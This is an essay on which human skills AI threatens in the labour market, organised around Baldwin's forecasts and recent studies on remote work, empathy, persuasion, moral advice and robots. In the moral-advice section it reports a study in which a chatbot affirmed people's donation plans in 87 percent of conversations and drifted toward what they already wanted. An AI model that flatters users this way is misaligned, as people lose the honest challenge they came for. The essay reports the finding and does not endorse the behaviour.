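Some of the evidence for that tidal wave came from an experiment that Baldwin ran with Michael Wade and Benjamin Bjerkan-Wade. They hired 200 university-educated online workers, 100 in the United States and 100 in South Africa. Half of each group used AI. Everyone drafted an email, came up with a concept for an advertisement and analysed data on sales growth. The researchers used language-processing software to help grade the answers on qualities such as professionalism, cultural sensitivity and technical accuracy.

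The Americans scored higher on all three tasks, with and without AI. AI raised the average score in both countries, but it raised the South Africans' more, so the gap narrowed. The Americans also cost more, and AI didn't change that difference, so the South Africans became better value.

The researchers then paid American online professionals to judge whether an American or a foreign worker had written each of the 600 answers. They were right about 60 percent of the time for answers written without AI, but their judgements were basically random for answers written with it.

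Without AI, the evaluators were right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. If each answer got one verdict, they were right for about 180 of the 300 answers, and a coin toss would be right for about 150. So AI removed a clue that was already weak. South African graduates tend to write fluent English, so workers in Brazil or Vietnam would probably be easier to spot without AI. The experiment can't show whether AI would hide them as well.

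Still, the result matters for anyone following Baldwin's 2019 advice. Knowing how an American client likes an email to sound is a kind of cultural fluency that used to come mostly from living in the US. It seems to be the sort of human, local skill that he expected to last, but in written work, AI now supplies much of it to anyone. AI may have made everyone sound alike, so that the Americans became harder to recognise too, but this wouldn't matter to a client choosing between two equally good emails.

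Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) report a similar result from an ordinary workplace in *Generative AI at Work*, which followed 5,172 customer support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant. With it, the agents resolved 15 percent more issues an hour on average, and the less skilled gained the most. There was also evidence that the agents' English became more fluent.

The experiment didn't test presence, because the evaluators saw only finished answers and never met or phoned the people who wrote them. If anything, its result makes presence more important, since local workers who can no longer stand out on paper have fewer other advantages. Phone calls may not help them for long. In July 2024 Baldwin warned English speakers to expect much tougher competition as simultaneous speech translation improves. Work that must be done in person is better protected for now, partly because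 of the cost of robots. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but can compete with people on price for only 0.3 percent of job tasks.

In their *Harvard Business Review* article "Gen AI Changes the Value Proposition of Foreign Remote Workers", Wade, Baldwin and Bjerkan-Wade (2025) advise firms to hire from a wider pool of people and to give them AI tools.

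### AI that works on its own

AI agents have since made the premise of the 2024 talk outdated. An agent carries out a job over many steps without a person directing each one, and by late 2026 agents routinely finish work that would take a skilled person hours. An agent could search the paralegal's documents, draft the letters and email the reluctant witness every morning until she replied.

There were earlier signs of this. In 2019 Baldwin described software that could read a customer's email to Swisscom, his phone company, change the subscription and update the bill, "all without humans". The 2024 Business Insider article that quoted him on power drills also reported a claim by the payments company Klarna that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Companies have reasons to exaggerate such figures, but an AI assistant can answer customers by itself, while a power drill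 needs a person to operate it.

His forecast about inequality depends on the same premise. *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work* (Ide and Talamas, 2025) models an advanced and an emerging economy that trade in problem-solving. In the model, restricting AI's autonomy everywhere shifts AI's benefits towards lower-skilled workers, which is close to the world Baldwin described. According to IESE Business School, when AI is autonomous, the most knowledgeable people specialise in hard problems and use agents for other work. The least knowledgeable may lose their jobs to the agents or work for the least successful managers.

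AI agents also compete with telemigrants, who work remotely from abroad. Baldwin expected AI to make firms hire more telemigrants, and he cited evidence that AI and remote-work technology complement each other, according to notes on a June 2024 talk in Markus' Academy's *The 3rd Big Shift in Globalization* (2025). The early market data mostly suggest the opposite. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found that freelancers in the most affected occupations on a large online platform lost work and earnings after ChatGPT and image generators arrived.

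*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) examines the same change from the firms' side. Online labour marketplaces received 0.66 percent of business spending in late 2021 and 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to beSpacific's summary. Over the same period, the share going to AI providers rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the businesses that used the marketplaces in the spring of 2022 had stopped three years later. The businesses that had relied most on freelancers cut their freelance spending by about a dollar for every three cents they spent on AI, which makes even very cheap telemigrants expensive by comparison.

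Baldwin may be partly right that the two technologies go together. UCLA Anderson Review reports that companies that invested heavily in remote work during the pandemic are adopting generative AI faster than similar firms, but are also cutting back on remote hiring faster. None of this rules out his forecast, because the marketplaces include domestic freelancers and firms can hire abroad through outsourcing companies instead. He doesn't seem to have given up on it either, since the subtitle of his November 2026 working paper, *The Global Office*, describes globalisation's frontier as "shifting from factories to offices".

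### Job descriptions and the "Holy Cow" moment

Baldwin allowed for more disruption in 2026. IMA India, which runs briefings for executives, summarised a talk in which he offered provocations rather than predictions. One was that AI will mainly destroy "job descriptions". Some occupations may shrink badly, and women may suffer more because they hold more of the jobs made up of tasks like copy-editing and translation. But he expects people to move to other work, as they have before, without a lasting fall in total employment.

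Whether an occupation shrinks depends on how much more of its work customers want once it gets cheaper. If AI halves the labour needed for a contract and a law firm's clients still want 1,000 contracts a year, half the work disappears. If lower prices raise demand to 2,000, the firm needs as many people as before, and any further demand creates jobs. In the nineteenth century, mechanisation made goods so much cheaper that factories hired more workers to meet demand. In the late twentieth, information technology pushed people out of manufacturing, but they found work in services.

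That history is reassuring about total employment only if displaced workers again have other jobs to move into. In his 2024 IMD article, Baldwin suggested there might be more work for coaches and educators. These are human jobs, but people can do much of the work by video, so they would pass only half of his 2019 test.

He also warned executives about what he calls a "Holy Cow" moment. People expect too much of a new technology at first, relax when little happens, and then find that it has advanced further than they planned for. AI could make this worse, because systems that improve their own agents and workflows may not keep to the steady pace that businesses assume. In December 2024 he had expected little displacement from a tool that needed a person to run it. By 2026 he was telling businesses not to assume they were safe because little had happened at first. A worker who has already gone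 through a list of chores would be wise to go through it again.

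## Whether human skills stay protected: the evidence to 2026

A skill can be safe from AI because machines can't do it, or because customers want a person to do it even when a machine could. Chess players now have only the second protection. Software can beat all of them, but fans still follow the best humans, and it causes a scandal when one player accuses another of getting help from a computer. Bookkeepers depend on the first, since hardly any customers care whether a person enters their invoices.

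If human skills are protected because AI can't match them, one better model can end that protection. Protection that comes from people preferring a human can survive any improvement in the technology, but it depends on tastes and prices. Baldwin's argument by elimination is mainly about what AI can't do. His London Underground example also requires passengers to prefer human help, because a screen on the platform could probably answer most lost passengers' questions.

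### Empathy and motivation

Others shared Baldwin's expectation that people skills would last. *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says that experts in 2017 assumed social skills and creativity would resist automation the most. It adds that therapy is now a popular use of AI.

AI does well at expressing empathy, at least in writing. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) compared replies from three language models and from people with a background in psychology to 101 Reddit posts by people looking for support. Readers rated the models about 4.2 for empathy and the people 3.7. The models' replies followed a formula, but somebody who receives only one is unlikely to notice. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, AI was also rated above experts, who included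 trained crisis responders.

The effect of learning that a reply came from AI is less clear. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people received AI-written replies about their own emotional situations. People told that a human had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive than those told it came from AI. Ratings fell when people suspected that the supposed human had used AI. This complicates Baldwin's later advice to work with AI, because a carer who lets a chatbot write her kind messages may lose the extra credit people give to a human reply.

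Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found hardly any such penalty. In their first experiment, participants rated relationship advice on a five-point scale. AI advice labelled as AI averaged 3.91, and human advice labelled as human averaged 3.64. This finding may differ from the previous one because these participants were judging advice to somebody else, and people probably care more about who is advising them when the problem is their own.

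People can rate AI replies higher and still choose to hear from a human. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked participants to imagine events such as visiting their father and finding that he had died. Participants then picked a reply from one of two decks, truthfully labeled "human" and "AI". In three studies, they chose the human deck 57, 58 and 62 percent of the time but rated the AI replies higher. The AI replies scored more than 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale when undergraduates had written the human replies, and about 0.2 points higher when crisis responders and the best amateurs had written them.

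So people want human comfort for more than the quality of the words, but the preference is modest. Even when human and AI replies were both free and instant, participants chose the AI's about two times in five. Outside the laboratory, chatbots are also available at three in the morning, when therapists usually aren't. Festor and colleagues cite surveys in which 52 percent of American teenagers regularly used AI as a conversation partner and a third of people in Britain had used it for emotional support. But they also note that Rubin's participants were willing to wait much longer for a human reply.

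*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested the skill of motivating people to act by measuring how much real money they gave to charity. The researchers hired 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, and paid them £140 an hour to chat by text with people who could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. People also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to.

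In the same researchers' tests on political opinions, the AI's advantage seemed to come from how much information it could supply. It sent replies of 294 words almost instantly, while champion debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Speech would slow the AI down in a similar way, so a canvasser on a doorstep might be as persuasive. But matching the AI would not save her job if it cost less, so her physical presence may protect her more than her persuasiveness.

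Running a demoralised team is also different from persuading a stranger to donate 15 pence more. When the researchers offered people another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers. A manager has to keep people motivated for years, and can change their workload or promote them. These experiments don't refute Baldwin's claim about motivation at work, mostly because they didn't test it.

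### Creativity

Baldwin had dropped creativity from his list by 2024, and later results in mathematics support that decision. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 AI-produced results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns problems such as splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Finding the best split is very hard, so programmers settle for a good one. The proof implies that for many such problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation is as hard as finding the best answer.

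Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for most of her career. In text messages that her husband quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she said that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a checker can test it by reading only a small part. The AI used none of the codes researchers already had, such as the long code and the short code, so its proof is hard to describe as copying patterns from human work.

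The AI was much worse at explaining its proof. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help and complained about irrelevant citations. She still suspects that a more natural proof exists. She can also imagine a "heavenly" future for mathematicians with vision and ideas of their own, in which AI helps them check and carry out those ideas. People would still choose what to work on, at least until AI gets better at choosing.

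Demand for human work offers little protection in mathematics, because a theorem is equally true whoever proves it. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone result when they heard rumours of the AI proof. They could still be first with their result, but few people would want a human version of a proof that already existed.

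In music, by contrast, fully AI-generated tracks draw only 1 to 3 percent of streams on the streaming service Deezer, though they make up more than half of new uploads on peak days. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a company announcement, reports these figures and says Deezer receives nearly 90,000 such tracks a day. It also reports that up to 85 percent of the streams they drew in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning someone faked the listening to collect royalties. If that rate still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks could be less than half a percent of all streams.

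Comparing uploads with streams exaggerates how firmly people have rejected AI music. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so few listeners will come across one by accident. And uploads made for fraud were never likely to win many fans.

Deezer surveyed 9,000 people, and 97 percent couldn't tell two AI songs from one human song. Quality therefore doesn't seem to be what holds AI music back. Yet 80 percent wanted AI music labelled, and 45 percent of streaming users wanted to filter it out. Deezer sells AI-detection technology, so it has an interest in these answers. If they are roughly right, human musicians depend on labelling, because listeners who can't hear the difference can favour humans only if somebody tells them who made the song.

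### Moral advice and taking the blame

Baldwin's 2019 list also included ethics. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) had GPT-4, a 2023 model, answer 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Online participants, business students and a panel of clergy and academics rated GPT-4's answers and Appiah's about equally useful. When they had to choose between the two without knowing the source, they picked GPT-4's answer 57 percent of the time.

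A larger experiment with 642 people studied trust in human and AI advisers. People who saw only the dilemmas chose a human adviser over AI 72.6 percent of the time. Those who saw both answers with truthful labels preferred the human's 53.2 percent of the time, and those who saw them without labels preferred it 46.3 percent of the time. Seeing the AI's answers therefore seems to remove most of the resistance to them.

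But some of that fall probably comes from how the questions were worded. The people who saw only the dilemmas said whom they would rather get advice from, while the others said which answer was more useful. Someone can find a chatbot's answer more useful and still want to talk to a person.

A good moral adviser also has to disagree sometimes. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to charity if they won. Some discussed it first with ChatGPT-5.5 and some with another participant. The AI affirmed the person's plans in 87 percent of conversations and never openly challenged them, while human advisers affirmed them in 47 percent.

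When the researchers asked the AI to make the decision itself, it gave away the full £97 in all 20 attempts. When it advised people and named a figure, it suggested about £37 on average, almost exactly what the human advisers suggested. It had apparently moved towards what each person already wanted. Participants still rated it as more trustworthy than the humans, but their donations did not differ detectably from those of people who got no advice. Hackenburg's AI did change what people gave, but it had instructions to raise money, while this one had only been told that someone would ask for advice.

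Beatrice Weder di Mauro, who holds Baldwin's old post as president of the Centre for Economic Policy Research, discusses in *AI, the future of economic research and of the many-handed economist* what AI means for economists who advise governments. As AI makes technical analysis cheap, she expects trust, accountability and "the willingness to be blamed when advice is wrong" to stay scarce. She admits that a minister may prefer the machine because it can give a firm answer where an economist would add caveats, but she thinks this less likely.

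The law also often requires a person to take responsibility for the work, as with chartered engineers and court lawyers, two examples given by 80,000 Hours. This keeps a person in the process, but it may not keep many. Suppose ten engineers each check and sign five designs a week. If AI does the checking and a signature takes half an hour, one engineer can sign all 50 in 25 hours. She might refuse to take responsibility for designs she has barely read, or demand far more money to do so. Either way, the signature requirement alone would not give the employer a reason to keep the other nine.

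### Robots and presence

The taxi driver in Stockholm, Baldwin's example, still doesn't compete with drivers in Delhi because the work must be done in person, but self-driving cars can compete with him. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several cities, and when 80,000 Hours wrote its guide, it was growing by more than 10 percent a month, fast enough to triple a fleet in a year.

Automation of most physical work is further behind. The internet holds vast amounts of text but no comparable record of how bodies move, so developers must collect that data with real robots. The guide predicts that automation will take longest in jobs that combine complex movement, unpredictable places and a need for high reliability, such as surgery and plumbing. Factory capacity is another limit, because the world makes robots in the millions and doing all physical work might take a billion.

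In 2016 Baldwin predicted that people abroad would clean hotel rooms by operating robots remotely. This would avoid the software problem, because the operator would decide what to do with a wet towel or a guest's passport. But the hotel would still have to buy and maintain the robot, and since robots are rarely as cheap as human workers, few hotels have a reason to do so yet.

The robot's speed matters as much as wages. Suppose a local cleaner costs £14 an hour, an operator abroad costs £2, and the robot costs £6 an hour to own and run. An hour's worth of the cleaner's work would then cost the hotel £8 if the robot matched her speed, but £24 if it worked a third as fast. The hotel saves money only if the robot works at more than about 57 percent of the cleaner's speed, even though the operator earns a seventh of her wage.

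If robots get that fast, the operators may not keep the work for long. Every room they clean would produce a record of how to do it, which is the kind of data developers lack.

Demand won't help the hotel cleaner much either, because guests are usually out when she works and care only that the room is clean. A teacher or a police officer is in a stronger position, because people might not want to hand those jobs fully to robots for a long time, even if the robots were good at them. Baldwin's advice to seek work that requires presence applies to both the cleaner and the teacher, but it is better advice for the teacher.

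### Messy jobs

Baldwin takes a job apart and asks who could do each piece. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, thinks taking a job apart may cost more than it saves. In *The task is not the job*, published in his newsletter Silicon Continent, he quotes a prediction by Microsoft's AI chief that AI will fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. He assumes for the sake of argument that such predictions are right about the technology, and asks whether the jobs would then disappear.

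Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that the labour market puts a price on jobs, and that what happens to a job depends on how costly it is to separate its tasks. Marginal Revolution's *Luis Garicano career advice* (2026) quotes his example of the head of engineering at a factory. She decides whom to hire, which machines to buy and where to put them, and she negotiates all of this with the workers and her bosses. AI might have more information than she does about machines, but not about which of her fitters would accept a new layout, because nobody has written that down.

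This covers two more of Baldwin's 2019 skills, managing people and dealing with unfamiliar situations. It also gives a reason to doubt the calculation for the paralegal in Leeds, in which software could take over 24 of her 40 hours. Suppose she gets to know a case by reading the documents, and without that reading she needs ten hours of briefing a week before she can talk to clients and witnesses. The firm then saves 14 hours instead of 24. The firm would leave her job intact only if separating the tasks added more than 24 hours of work a week.

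That condition is hard to meet, and AI agents are making it harder. An agent that has read every document in the case can brief her in a few minutes. Garicano's argument is therefore much stronger for the head of engineering than for the paralegal, whose knowledge comes mostly from files.

### Who will pay for the human touch

Adam Ozimek, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation in Washington, is more optimistic about demand. In the group's podcast *AI and the Human Touch* (2026), he points out that inventors automated the piano in the 1890s with the player piano, which plays music from a roll of paper. Hotels and restaurants still hire pianists, and player pianos are now hard to find. Sound films eliminated the jobs of the musicians who accompanied silent ones, yet more than 200,000 people work as musicians or composers in the United States, the most since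 the data began in 1850.

The record is less impressive than it sounds, because the American population is about 15 times larger than it was in 1850. Ozimek's better argument is that the human touch is what economists call a normal good, meaning that people buy more of it as they get richer. Americans eat out more than ever, although they could eat more cheaply at home. By this reasoning, if AI makes people richer, they would spend some of the money on waiters, live bands and attentive salespeople.

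Which services gain customers depends on who gets richer. A bookkeeper who has lost her job will probably eat out less. If most of the gains go to owners of AI companies, ordinary restaurants may lose customers while demand grows for private tea tastings, which 80,000 Hours suggests as a promising luxury.

Preferences can also change, as they did for many of Meincke's participants once they saw the AI's advice. Bank clerks are an example over a longer period. After cash machines arrived, the number of clerks in an average American branch fell from 21 to 13. But branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and total employment of clerks rose for two decades. Clerks spent less time counting money and more time talking to customers, as Baldwin would have advised. Then customers moved to online banking, and the number of clerks fell. The numbers of cashiers and telemarketers,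 who deal with people all day, have also been falling for years.

Pay may fall even where demand for workers stays strong. Waiters need social skills and have to be physically present, but 80,000 Hours notes that people can enter the job fairly quickly. When ride-hailing apps made it easier to become a driver, the number of drivers tripled and their pay fell by about 20 percent, even though customers were spending enough to raise drivers' total pay to about 2.4 times its previous level.

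The same could happen in care work if displaced office workers turn to it. Many care jobs take only weeks to learn, and customers' growing wealth won't necessarily raise pay, because governments fund much of the work. In Britain, for example, the government effectively decides how many nurses the National Health Service employs. A council with money for 1,000 care workers has to consider offering higher pay if only 900 people apply, but not if 1,500 apply because local offices have stopped hiring.

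Pay should hold up better in work that people want a human to do and that takes years to learn. A 20-year-old can train as a child psychologist, but a bookkeeper who loses her job at 55 would be close to retirement by the time she qualified.
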